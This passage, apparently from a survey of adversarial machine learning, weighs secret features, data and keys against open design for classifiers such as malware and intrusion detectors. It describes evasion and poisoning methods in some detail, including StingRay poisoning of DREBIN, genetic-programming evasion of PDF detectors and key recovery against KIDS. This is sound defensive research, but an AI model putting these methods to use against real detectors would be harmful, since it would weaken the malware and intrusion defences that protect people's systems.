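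The 43 and 71 percent are the reverse of what we should expect. An attacker who knows the model can always ignore that knowledge and use a surrogate, so knowing more should never make the best available attack worse. When it seems to, the direct attack's search has probably got stuck. Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal in a version of Inception v3 that had gone through a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. A one-step attack on the model itself produced an error rate of 26.6 percent, while adversarial images made using the undefended Inception v4 produced 36.3 percent.

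Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this reversal among the warning signs of masking. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attackers, but seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Athalye and colleagues replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, and averaged over many draws where the model was random. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

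Athalye and colleagues note that some defences break the gradient on purpose and others by accident. Either way, a defence that only hides the gradient can look robust when it isn't. The problem persists. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls gradient masking one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and then fails, and shows that two existing tests would have revealed the masking in the defence it examines.

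*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) argues that an attacker can use a surrogate model to evade a defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's wrong predictions in place. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights are secret, because secrecy doesn't change its predictions either. The attacker still has to build a good enough surrogate, and how hard that is depends on the task.

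### Open design and added obscurity

The assumption that an attacker knows everything but a key is much older than adversarial examples. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, includes "open design" among its principles for secure computers. Under this principle, protection should depend on "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords" rather than on attackers' ignorance. Separating the keys from the mechanism also lets outsiders review the mechanism without endangering the keys.

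Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applies these principles to learned models and concludes that a secret design gains the defender little. An insider can leak a hidden model, or someone can extract it by taking apart a device that runs it. An attacker who can query the model can also train a substitute and build attacks on that, which works because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. Papernot's further claim that attacking a hidden model is rarely harder than attacking an open one seems too strong, because images built on another network fooled the undefended Inception v3 much less often than images built on v3 itself.

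Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is more favourable to secrecy. Under it, designers compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. In Papernot's example, a model gives no answer when its confidence is low. An attacker can adapt to any confidence threshold the defender sets, but doing so takes more work. By this standard, a secret that only slows attackers down may still be worth keeping.

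Biggio and Roli list four kinds of defence under "security by obscurity", all meant to frustrate attackers who probe a system:

- collecting training data at varying times and places
- using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, such as combinations of several models
- denying access to the classifier or its training data
- randomising the output so that attackers get imperfect feedback

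A defender who treats the features as public and the rest as secret is denying access to the classifier and its data. Randomising the output, by contrast, could meet Carlini and colleagues' two conditions if the randomness is fresh each time. So the label covers both secrets that the strict view allows and secrets that it doesn't. Biggio and Roli say such defences may not always help, and give gradient masking as an example of failure. They leave open how far randomisation hinders an attacker who is training a surrogate.

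In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) look at what AI researchers can learn from computer security's long argument about openness. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it is risky and gives a false sense of security, but they concede that the intuition behind it is technically correct. If a company builds in the best available protections and then doesn't disclose how the system works, attackers may have a harder time, since they first have to figure the system out.

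One can tell whether secrecy is a classifier's only defense or an extra one by imagining that the secret gets out. If a vendor has tested its malware detector against attackers who have the weights, and also keeps the weights private, a leak removes only an extra layer of protection. If the detector stops evasion only because nobody has the weights, a leak removes all its protection against evasion. Outsiders can't tell the two vendors apart before a leak, because both have a secret model and neither has had a break-in.

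### Worst-case tests and realistic attackers

Critics, including Huang and colleagues, reply that planning only for an attacker with full knowledge may be too pessimistic. The survey by Grosse and colleagues found that few companies give outsiders the access such an attacker needs. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their parameters closely. Tramèr and colleagues agree that white-box security is the ideal but consider security against attackers without the parameters "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for models in use.

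Defending against a worst-case attacker can also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Fenaux and colleagues compared models hardened against adversarial examples with ordinary ones. On unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the ordinary models averaged 94.0 percent accuracy and the hardened ones 87.7 percent. On ImageNet the averages were 75.8 and 71.7 percent. The gaps are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost through hardening, because the comparison is between different models, not the same models before and after. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. They also say that a test of a spam detector whose attackers cannot reach the model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

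The best argument for the worst-case test is that its result still holds after a leak. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of malicious files even when the attacker has the features, data and weights. An attacker who knows less should do no better, so the figure will still hold if someone steals the model. If the same detector catches 95 percent when the attacker lacks the weights, that figure holds only until the attacker gets them. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. *RobustBlack* (2024) offers some empirical support, finding that adversarial training is enough to withstand most of the leading black-box attacks.

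But the bound depends on which attacks were tried. Biggio and Roli call it an empirical upper bound on the damage, and a cleverer attack can exceed it, as happened with the ICLR defences. Only a mathematical proof rules out cleverer attacks, and Carlini and colleagues note that existing proofs generally cover particular inputs, not every input the model might receive.

A defender can also run both tests and use the gap between them to measure how much the secret contributes. Fenaux and colleagues made a similar comparison for one small secret, whether a model has been hardened at all. They treated attack and defence as a game and compared the attacker's best result with and without that knowledge. Hiding whether the model was hardened made no difference in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection. In the other 11, it reduced the model's error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage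 points.

Hardening the models mattered far more than hiding whether they were hardened. With one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, attackers who matched their surrogate to the target caused an error rate of 58 percent on ordinary models and 36 percent on hardened ones. Hiding which kind was in use lowered the error rate by another third of a percentage point. This result doesn't measure the value of hiding weights or training data, which are much larger secrets, but it is what one would expect if obscurity works best as a small addition to a sound defence.

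### Recent positions on full knowledge

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour testing against attackers with full knowledge, even when they doubt that real attackers have it. Schwinn and colleagues, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), observe that the white-box setting has become the most common in robustness research. They say it measures a defence most accurately because it permits the strongest attacks. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds the practical reason that the structure or code of many detectors is public and attackers can infer or steal the rest. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defences for a language model against attackers who know about them, expressly to avoid security through obscurity.

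Others treat full knowledge as a stress test and also report a more realistic test. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, calls white-box attacks less common in real applications but a rigorous benchmark. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) uses white-box attacks as the worst case and query-based attacks as the realistic threat. One of the query-based attacks succeeded 24.3 percent of the time, after an average of 2,847 queries. A vendor can use such a figure to judge how much effort an outsider would need, which the worst-case figure doesn't show.

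*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) applies the strict standard to its own defence. The attackers use machine learning to extract information from the power consumption of a chip running someone else's model. The defence disturbs the data they learn from, following a fixed public rule. At its strongest setting, it cut one attacking model's accuracy to 45.5 percent, but accuracy rose to 56.5 percent when the attacker retrained on examples disturbed by the same rule. The paper therefore classes the defence as obfuscation and claims no security against an attacker who adapts. It suggests that a secret pattern, newly generated for each use of the model, would be more likely to withstand such an attacker.

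## The case for hiding the features or choosing them with a key

Both positions so far assume that the attacker will have the feature list. A third view is that defenders who publish the features and keep the training data secret are hiding the wrong part. An attacker without the training data can collect similar data and train a surrogate model, but the surrogate is useful only if it uses roughly the same features as the real classifier. If the defender keeps some features secret, the surrogate may be poor however much data the attacker collects.

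Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) observe in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that security vendors often protect themselves by keeping their features secret, not their algorithms. A commercial malware detector may have a public architecture and combine obvious features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score for the file. Grosse and colleagues also remark that feature encodings in malware detection are secret.

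### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues wanted to measure how much each kind of ignorance costs an attacker. They describe the attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the model its name:

- Features: the subset of features that the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that the attacker uses in place of the real one.
- Instances: the labelled examples available to the attacker.
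- Leverage: the subset of features that the attacker can change.

The first three correspond roughly to X, f and D in Biggio and Roli's notation, with the learned parameters counted as part of the algorithm. Leverage isn't a kind of knowledge, since someone may know that a classifier uses the age of a web domain and still be unable to change a domain's age.

Suciu and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge of the features as a matter of degree, whereas most earlier work assumed the features were known. They ask which features could stay secret and whether the attacker can see their exact values. A vendor might compute some features with its own analysis tool or derive them from its training data, as a spam filter does when it counts rare words in its users' mail. Features derived from the training data stay secret only as long as the data do. Even if a feature is secret, the attacker may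 be able to change it indirectly or find another feature that behaves much like it.

Suciu and colleagues sorted earlier attacks by these dimensions and found that several required knowledge of every feature, although this requirement was not stated. One was Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines. The omission does little harm for images, where the features are pixels, but it matters for a malware detector.

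An attacker with partial knowledge can also misjudge how well an attack works. Suciu and colleagues therefore report up to three success rates. The perceived rate is the share of attacks that work on the attacker's own surrogate. The actual rate is the share that work on the victim if the attacker launches only those that worked on the surrogate. The potential rate is the share that would work on the victim if the attacker launched all of them.

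### Evading a digit classifier

Suciu and colleagues ran their evasion experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a neural network that classified 98.95 percent of them correctly. The attack, called JSMA, changes the pixels that do most to push the network towards a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. They ran 100 attacks for each kind of attacker. To hide features, they cropped a border from the images that the attacker used for training and for building the attack, and put it back before showing the altered image to the victim.

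| What the attacker lacked | Perceived success | Potential success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| About a third of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Nearly two thirds of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| One of the network's hidden layers | 99% | 10% |
| Half the neurons in the fully connected hidden layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30 percent of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 20 percent of the training images, with similar ones added | 90–96% | 18–19% |

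Attackers without access to all the pixels did worst, and they had no way of knowing it. For the attacker with access to the fewest pixels, 86% of attacks succeeded on the surrogate, but only 7% worked on the victim.

But these numbers don't clearly favour hiding features over hiding data. An attacker with 70 percent of the victim's own training images fell from 80 to 18 percent, a much larger drop than the further one to 3 or 7. Almost any mismatch between surrogate and victim was enough to ruin this attack. The cropping result looks odd for the same reason. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the narrower frame is almost always blank, and an attacker who can't see it has lost very little information about digits. Limited leverage doesn't explain the drop either. When Suciu and colleagues let a fully informed attacker change only 62 percent of the image, the success rate stayed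 at 80 percent. (It fell to 34 percent at 41 percent of the image, and to 4 percent at 18 percent.)

The weakness may lie in the attack. JSMA usually stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the altered image, which leaves the image close to the surrogate's boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. An attack that went well past the boundary, like the PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues, might have lost less effectiveness.

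Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had earlier reported success rates above 80 percent on digits with a surrogate. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to how the earlier attackers built their training set. Those attackers generated new images systematically instead of drawing them at random, which gave them a surrogate much closer to the victim. They labelled the images by querying the victim, which the attackers in the FAIL experiments could not do.

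### Poisoning an Android malware detector

The evidence for hiding features is better in the experiment on DREBIN, a published detector of malicious Android apps. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine with 545,333 features, each recording whether an app contains a particular item. Some items come from the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. Others, such as suspicious system calls and web addresses, come from its code. The dataset contains 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious.

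Here the attacker has written a malicious app and wants the detector to pass it. Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack for this, called StingRay, that leaves the malicious app unchanged. The attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it, adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each, and releases them. If the defender collects these apps and labels them harmless, the next version of the detector learns to treat the added features as harmless. Each crafted app gets a different handful of features, so none looks much like the malicious one. The attacker could use at most 425 crafted apps, half a percent of the training set.

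The attack depends on the crafted apps getting the harmless label. Suciu and colleagues checked this by building real apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs and had supplied DREBIN's original labels. Of 11,847 apps built from software that VirusTotal still considered harmless, 10,536 (89 percent) got the harmless label.

They then ran 1,717 attacks for each kind of attacker:

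| What the attacker lacked | Perceived success | Actual success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 40 percent of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80 percent of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The algorithm, replaced by another for linear models | 42% | 33% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90 percent of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| All the training apps, with 8,514 similar ones | 53% | 21% |
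| All the training apps, with 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |

Hiding 40 percent of the features protected the detector better than hiding all the training data. With those features hidden, only about one in six of the attacks that seemed to work did work. Launching the other attacks too would have raised the success rate only from 12 to 13 percent. For the attacker with 43,865 similar apps, it would have raised the rate from 29 to 39 percent, so secret training data worked partly by making the attacker give up on attacks that would have succeeded.

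Missing features damage the attack so much because the attacker relies on the surrogate to choose which features to make look harmless. Suppose that a malicious app is suspicious mainly because of three permissions and a web address, and that the attacker's surrogate doesn't include the permissions. The surrogate then flags the app because of the address. The attacker trains the real detector to treat the address as harmless, sees that the surrogate no longer flags the app, and releases it. The real detector still catches the app because of the three permissions. Collecting more apps would not have helped, because the attacker still wouldn't have known to record the permissions.

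Suciu and colleagues conclude that, for a linear classifier, feature secrecy is "the most promising direction for achieving attack resilience". That is a fair conclusion from their results, but a defender would have trouble hiding 40 percent of DREBIN's features, because they come from a public file format and from app code that anyone can decompile. Suciu and colleagues reverse-engineered DREBIN's feature extraction to build their test apps.

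The result also doesn't carry over to images. StingRay was tested against a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with each attack trying to get one particular picture misread, such as a dog as a cat. With full knowledge, 70 percent of attacks succeeded. With the outer parts of the images hidden from the attacker, 63 or 71 percent did, depending on how much was hidden. Attackers who lacked some of the training images or had a smaller network succeeded 62 to 69 percent of the time. These secrets gave little protection because the outer parts of a photograph contain little information about the animal in the middle, and because the attack used general-purpose representations that similar networks share, so it didn't need an exact copy of the network.

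### What the attacker can change

Limiting which features the attacker could change also helped, and it doesn't require a secret. When an attacker who knew everything about DREBIN could change only features from the manifest, about 40 percent of the total, the attack's success rate fell from 50 to 32 percent.

The effect was larger in two other systems that Suciu and colleagues poisoned with full knowledge. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using tweets and public vulnerability databases. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases, and only 6 percent of attacks succeeded. The other predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, using signs such as misconfigured servers and blacklisted addresses. Attackers succeeded 63 percent of the time when they could influence many of these features and 5 percent when they could influence few.

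On CIFAR-10, attackers with less leverage had slightly more success, up to 78 percent, apparently because smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous. So the advice doesn't always hold. But where a defender has a choice, a feature that attackers can't alter seems better than one they don't know about, because it still works after a leak.

### Eight attackers against the same detector

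In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017) also studied DREBIN, but under evasion attacks, and their results are less encouraging for hiding features. An attacker may or may not know each of three things, the training data, the features and the algorithm, which makes eight kinds of attacker, from fully informed to blind. Abaid and colleagues tested all eight on their own copy of DREBIN, which caught 92 percent of malware, close to the original's 94 percent.

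No attacker can query the detector. Each trains a surrogate and uses its weights to edit a malicious app, removing the features that most strongly indicate malware and adding those that most strongly indicate a harmless app. Attackers without the training data use 5,650 other apps. If they lack the feature list, they guess that the detector looks at the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, which earlier research had found to be good signs of malware.

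The targets were 1,010 malicious apps that the detector caught, so detection started at 100 percent. Every attacker who knew either the features or the training data reduced it to 0, with fewer than 25 changes per app. The blind attacker reduced it to 12 percent. In these runs, attackers could add any feature but could remove only those a real malware author can disguise, for example by encoding the name of a function and decoding it when the app runs.

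The blind attacker's guess consisted of two of the six feature categories that DREBIN uses, though, so the attacker was not fully blind. Abaid and colleagues admit that they couldn't find a plausible guess without overlap, because DREBIN already extracts nearly everything an app offers. The substitute malware also came from DREBIN's own collection, although they had removed it from the detector's training set. A vendor with unusual features and malware that nobody else has seen would be harder to attack than DREBIN was.

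When attackers in the study could remove features but not add any, hiding the features gave more protection than hiding the training data. Attackers who knew the features but not the training data lowered detection to below 30 percent, while those who knew only the training data lowered it to 55 percent. The feature list was also the more useful of the two to attackers in the poisoning experiment. Once attackers could add harmless features as well, both groups lowered detection to 0.

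This probably explains much of the gap between the two DREBIN studies. To evade a linear detector, an attacker only needs to bring a sum below zero, and any harmless-looking features will do, including ones found by guessing. A StingRay attacker has to neutralise the specific features that give one app away, so a single hidden feature can make the attack fail.

The type of classifier also mattered. Abaid and colleagues replaced DREBIN's linear model with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. When the attacker didn't know the features, most attacks hardly reduced detection, and the most successful one left it at 78 percent. This isn't strong support for hiding features and using a non-linear model, because the random forest was a poor detector. According to a footnote, it caught only 4 percent of malware when trained on the DREBIN collection, where malicious apps are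 rare, and 50 percent when trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. The apps it did catch were presumably the most blatant, and no vendor would accept such a miss rate for the sake of robustness.

A neural network's results fell in between, but without the training data, the blind attacker did better than the attacker who knew the features. Abaid and colleagues call this behaviour unpredictable and suggest that a real attacker might have to try several sets of features to find the best one. A defender can't rely on more secrecy to give more protection, at least against imperfect attacks like these.

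### Evasion without a feature list

All these attackers worked from a surrogate. An attacker who can submit files to the real classifier and see its scores has much less need to know the features, because the classifier extracts them itself. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) showed this in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* with two detectors of malicious PDF files, evading both with all 500 files they tried.

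One of the detectors, PDFrate, is a random forest that uses the number, positions and lengths of a PDF's objects, and metadata such as the author and creation date. The other, Hidost, is a non-linear support vector machine that checks for 6,087 paths in a PDF's tree of objects. Its designers built it to resist evasion, and in their own harshest test, the number of malicious files it missed rose from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

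Xu and colleagues used genetic programming, a search method that imitates evolution. The program starts with a malicious PDF and makes 48 random variants of it by deleting objects, inserting objects from three harmless PDFs, or swapping one object for another. It sends the variants to the detector and keeps those with the lowest scores. It also opens each one in a virtual machine to check that the malware still contacts the same internet addresses, and it replaces any variant that has stopped working. It then changes the survivors again, for up to 20 generations, until a working variant passes as harmless. The program reuses sequences of changes that worked on one file to speed up its search on the next.

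On one desktop computer, this took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost. Most of that time went into checking that the malware still worked.

The attacker in this setting knows that the detectors examine the structure of a PDF rather than, for example, the JavaScript inside it. This tells the attacker what kind of changes to make, and no other knowledge of the features is necessary. In one case, the program inserted pages from a harmless file, and the PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. Xu and colleagues found afterwards that the most important change was the number of fonts, which had risen from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely include text, so the detector had learned to treat a PDF without fonts as suspicious, and an attacker could exploit this without knowing that fonts were among the features.

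Xu and colleagues did not test whether undisclosed features would have stopped the search. PDFrate uses 202 features, of which its designers described only 135. The attack was on an open-source copy trained on those 135, which classifies about as well as the original, so the search never faced the other 67. Since the search uses only the score, there is no obvious reason why hidden features would have defeated it, though they might have slowed it down.

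Hiding the scores would do more. Xu and colleagues say their method relies heavily on the scores and might become infeasible without them. But they doubt that hiding the scores is enough, because an attacker can practise on a different detector. For 388 of the 500 malicious files (77.6 percent), variants built to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, even though the two detectors use different features and training data. Only two files had variants built to evade PDFrate that also evaded Hidost. Changing the object paths that Hidost checks also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, but an attacker can change those counts and positions a great deal without changing many of the paths.

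An attacker with the wrong feature list can therefore do very well or fail almost completely, depending on how that list relates to the defender's. The defender usually doesn't know which detector the attacker will practise on. Xu and colleagues instead conclude that both detectors rely on superficial features, which reflect how people happened to write the malware in the training set. PDFrate counts the keyword /JavaScript, for example, but the PDF reader they targeted runs the script even without it. Xu and colleagues recommend deeper features that are hard to change without breaking the malware, which amounts to limiting the attacker's leverage.

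### When hidden features help

Hidden features seem to protect a classifier when the attacker gets no feedback from it, has to plan the attack on a surrogate, and can't guess substitute features that respond to the same changes. A vendor's reputation score meets these conditions better than most features because it depends on the vendor's own records rather than the file's contents. The DREBIN poisoning experiment is the best evidence of a large effect, but its design guaranteed these conditions, since the attacker could not find or replace the missing features.

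The protection shrinks quickly as the conditions fail. Attackers who guessed two of DREBIN's six categories got most of the benefit of knowing them all, and attackers who could see scores needed hardly any knowledge. An attacker who controls the whole object also has an advantage over one who controls a small part of it. Someone who can insert seventy fonts and sixty pages changes dozens of features at once, probably including some of the secret ones.

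A hidden feature list also falls short of Carlini and colleagues' two conditions, because it is slow to replace after a leak and queries can reveal parts of it. Some researchers have tried to fix this by making the secret small and replaceable. In their schemes, the learning procedure and the full set of candidate features can be public, but a secret key determines which features the classifier uses or how it transforms them.

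### Choosing features with a key

Abaid and colleagues suggest retraining a detector often on different random subsets of its features, though they didn't test this. The simplest way to do it with a key is to seed a random number generator with the key and have it pick, say, 500 of 1,000 candidate features. If the key leaks, the defender draws another and retrains on the same data, which is much less work than inventing new features.

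The huge number of possible keys is a poor measure of security here, because an almost right guess about a feature subset may be good enough, unlike an almost right cipher key. Suppose that an attacker needs to change five of the features in use to evade the detector, and that all changes count equally. The attacker doesn't know which half of the candidate features are in use, so adds 20 harmless-looking ones from the full list. On average 10 of them will be in use, and the chance that at least five are is about 99.4 percent. Replacing the key also achieves less than it seems to, because two random halves of the list have about half their features in common.

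Using a smaller subset of the features makes guessing harder but gives the detector less evidence. If the unused features are redundant, the detector loses little accuracy, but a surrogate trained on them will learn nearly the same thing as the detector. If they aren't redundant, the key hides something important, but the detector misses more malware. Changing only the names of the features, as Google did when it hashed those of its phishing filter, avoids the loss of accuracy but doesn't change what the detector measures.

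### Keyed intrusion detectors

Researchers in network security tried keyed features before most of the work on adversarial images. An anomaly detector for network traffic learns what normal packets look like and flags those that look different. In a mimicry attack, the attacker pads a malicious packet with normal-looking bytes until it no longer stands out. Choosing the padding is harder if the attacker doesn't know how the detector will extract features from the packet.

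Anagram, a detector of this kind, learns which short sequences of bytes occur in normal traffic. In its randomised version, a secret mask divides each packet into parts, and the detector examines each part separately. Padding that makes the whole packet look normal may still leave one part looking abnormal. The detector needs intact sequences to compare with those it has learned, so the mask can't divide the packet too finely. A more elaborate secret is therefore likely to make detection less reliable.

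*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) describes an efficient way to recover the mask, which determines how the detector divides packets. An attacker can do this by sending chosen inputs to the detector for a short time and observing how it reacts. An attacker who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if there had been no randomisation. This is probably because the detector no longer sees the packet whole, so the attacker can arrange the malicious bytes around the cuts. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure to the attack.

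KIDS (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010), short for Keyed Intrusion Detection System, makes both the learned model and the anomaly score depend on a key. It splits the contents of each packet into words and learns which words are normal. The key is the set of characters that separate words. With "=" and "&" as the key, the text "name=anna&id=7" becomes "name", "anna", "id" and "7". With "n" and "m" as the key, it becomes "a", "e=a" and "a&id=7". An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which words a packet will be split into, and so can't pad it with normal ones. Using a key seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, as Mrdovic and Drazenovic found that KIDS detected attacks in web traffic equally well with different keys.

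Five years later, Tapiador and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, showed that finding the key is "extremely simple" for an attacker who can send requests to KIDS and get some feedback. They describe attacks for two settings they consider realistic, and each attack needs only a small number of queries. They conclude that KIDS doesn't have the security properties its designers claimed.

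A key that sets which byte values are separators has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, because each of the 256 values either is or isn't one. That is far too many to try, but an attacker who can find out about one value at a time needs only a few hundred probes. A well-designed cipher prevents this by making every part of the output depend on every part of the key, so a partly correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. A detector can't easily do the same, because it has to give similar packets similar scores to avoid raising an alarm at every small variation in normal traffic. That regularity lets an attacker test the key piece by piece.

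Tapiador and colleagues and *Randomized anagram revisited* both assume that the attacker can observe some reaction from the detector. Many intrusion detectors report only to their owner, so an outsider would have to infer the reaction from something else, such as a blocked connection. Neither result shows that a keyed detector is worthless against an attacker who sees no reaction. But an ordinary secret feature list also works best against that attacker, so the key mainly makes it easier to recover from a leak.

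### Keyed image classifiers

Hiding an image classifier's features is pointless because everyone knows its inputs are pixels, but a secret key can be used to scramble them. Taran and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks*, appealed directly to Kerckhoffs's principle. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the classifier's output for any input. The only secret is a key that determines how the system transforms each image, for example by rearranging its pixels. A network trained on images transformed in the same way then classifies the result. An attacker who computes gradients on an ordinary network is therefore using a different arrangement of pixels from the one the classifier receives.

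Rearranging a whole photograph lowers accuracy, because image networks rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, therefore scrambled or encrypted pixels only within small blocks, so the network could still recognise the overall picture. Blocks four pixels wide worked best. On CIFAR-10, their best version correctly classified 92.3 percent of ordinary images and 91.5 percent of images altered by a standard gradient attack. An unprotected network correctly classified 95.5 percent of ordinary images. On ImageNet, the key reduced ordinary accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. Both losses in ordinary accuracy are smaller than the roughly six-point gap between hardened and ordinary models on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Fenaux and colleagues.

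Such small losses for so much robustness are suspicious, because the key may do little more than mask the gradient. Rusu and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, designed an attack specifically for keyed defences, in which an attacker without the key trains a stand-in for the secret transformation and computes gradients through it. The attack defeated an existing keyed defence that had looked robust in standard tests.

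Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, whose key is the random seed for a small network that re-encodes each image. It withstood several attacks, including their new one, and the stronger general-purpose attacks needed the seed. They present this as experimental evidence, not proof, and stress that the result depends heavily on trying a broad range of attacks tailored to the defence. The key-recovery attack on KIDS came five years after KIDS was published, so a keyed image defence may be unbroken only because no one with the right attack has tried it yet.

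## Can an attacker who knows the features do without the training data?

A defender who accepts that the features are public, and has no key to scramble them, can still hide the training data and the model. To evade that defender's classifier, an attacker has to replace both, usually through a surrogate attack, which many of the experiments described so far used in some form. The more closely the replacement has to match the original, the more protection secrecy gives, but for evasion a loose match is often enough.

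### The attack step by step

Biggio and colleagues set out the standard version in 2013:

1. The attacker collects objects of the kind the classifier judges, such as malicious and harmless PDF files, and uses the known feature list to turn each one into a vector.
2. The attacker labels the vectors. If the real classifier answers queries, its verdicts make the best labels, because the attacker wants to copy its behaviour, mistakes included. Otherwise the attacker uses the true labels.
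3. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on the labelled vectors.
4. The attacker takes the malicious object that has to get through and changes its features to lower the surrogate's score as far as possible, within a limit on the total change.
5. The attacker builds a real object with those features and submits it.

An attacker who uses the true labels sends nothing to the real classifier until the last step, so the defender gets no warning.

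The fourth step is the evasion problem of a fully informed attacker, with the surrogate's score ĝ in place of the real one. The attacker looks for the x that minimises

ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original malicious file and d measures the distance from it. For PDFs, Biggio and colleagues added up the changes in all the keyword counts, so d_max was simply the number of keywords the attacker could add. The attacker follows the gradient of ĝ until the score stops falling.

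A low score from the surrogate can be misleading, though. A classifier learns from examples, and where there are no examples, hardly anything constrains its score. The search may drift into an empty region where ĝ happens to be low and the real score is high. It may also get stuck on a flat stretch where even the surrogate still flags the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second thing to aim for:

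F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks towards zero with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates how common legitimate files are around x, and λ sets how much this estimate counts. A large λ pulls the search towards regions where legitimate files are common. The surrogate had data to learn from in those regions, and the real classifier has to give low scores there if it is accurate. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component.

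They illustrated its effect by changing an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7. Without the mimicry component, the final image looked only faintly like a 7, although the classifier reliably labeled it as one. Adding the component made it look like a mixture of the two digits. The faint resemblance was enough in this demonstration because the attacker knew the model. An attacker working from a surrogate has more reason to want the mixture, because a second classifier is more likely to label it a 7 too. But mimicry usually requires more changes, since the search no longer takes the most direct route.

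In their study of Flash malware, Maiorca and colleagues replaced the mimicry component with a simpler method, running the search once from the malicious file and once from a harmless file moved to within the permitted distance. They also distinguished two ways an attack can succeed. In *blind-spot* evasion, the changed file lies far from all the training examples, and the defender can fix the problem by retraining on such files. In *mimicry* evasion, the changed file has the same feature values as harmless files, so no classifier that uses only those features can tell them apart. Hiding the data and parameters can't stop perfect mimicry, because the attacker needs only the features and some harmless files to copy.

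### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models. Suppose the attacker can move x a short distance ε in any direction. To a first approximation, the best possible step lowers the real score g by ε‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the real gradient. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along its gradient instead, and lowers the real score by

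ε (∇ĝ · ∇g) / ‖∇ĝ‖

Dividing this by the best possible reduction gives

(∇ĝ · ∇g) / (‖∇ĝ‖ ‖∇g‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. (Demontis and colleagues work with the classifier's loss, a measure of its error that the attacker tries to raise, but the argument is the same.)

In an invented example, a linear detector with weights (3, −2, 1) gives a malicious file a score of 3.2. The approximation is exact for a linear detector. The table compares an attacker who knows the weights with one whose surrogate has slightly wrong weights and one who doesn't know the first feature exists.

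| Weights the attacker works from | Cosine with the real weights | Fall in real score per unit of change | Change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 1) | 1 | 3.74 | 0.855 |
| (2.5, −2, 0.5) | 0.99 | 3.70 | 0.864 |
| (0, −2, 1) | 0.60 | 2.24 | 1.431 |

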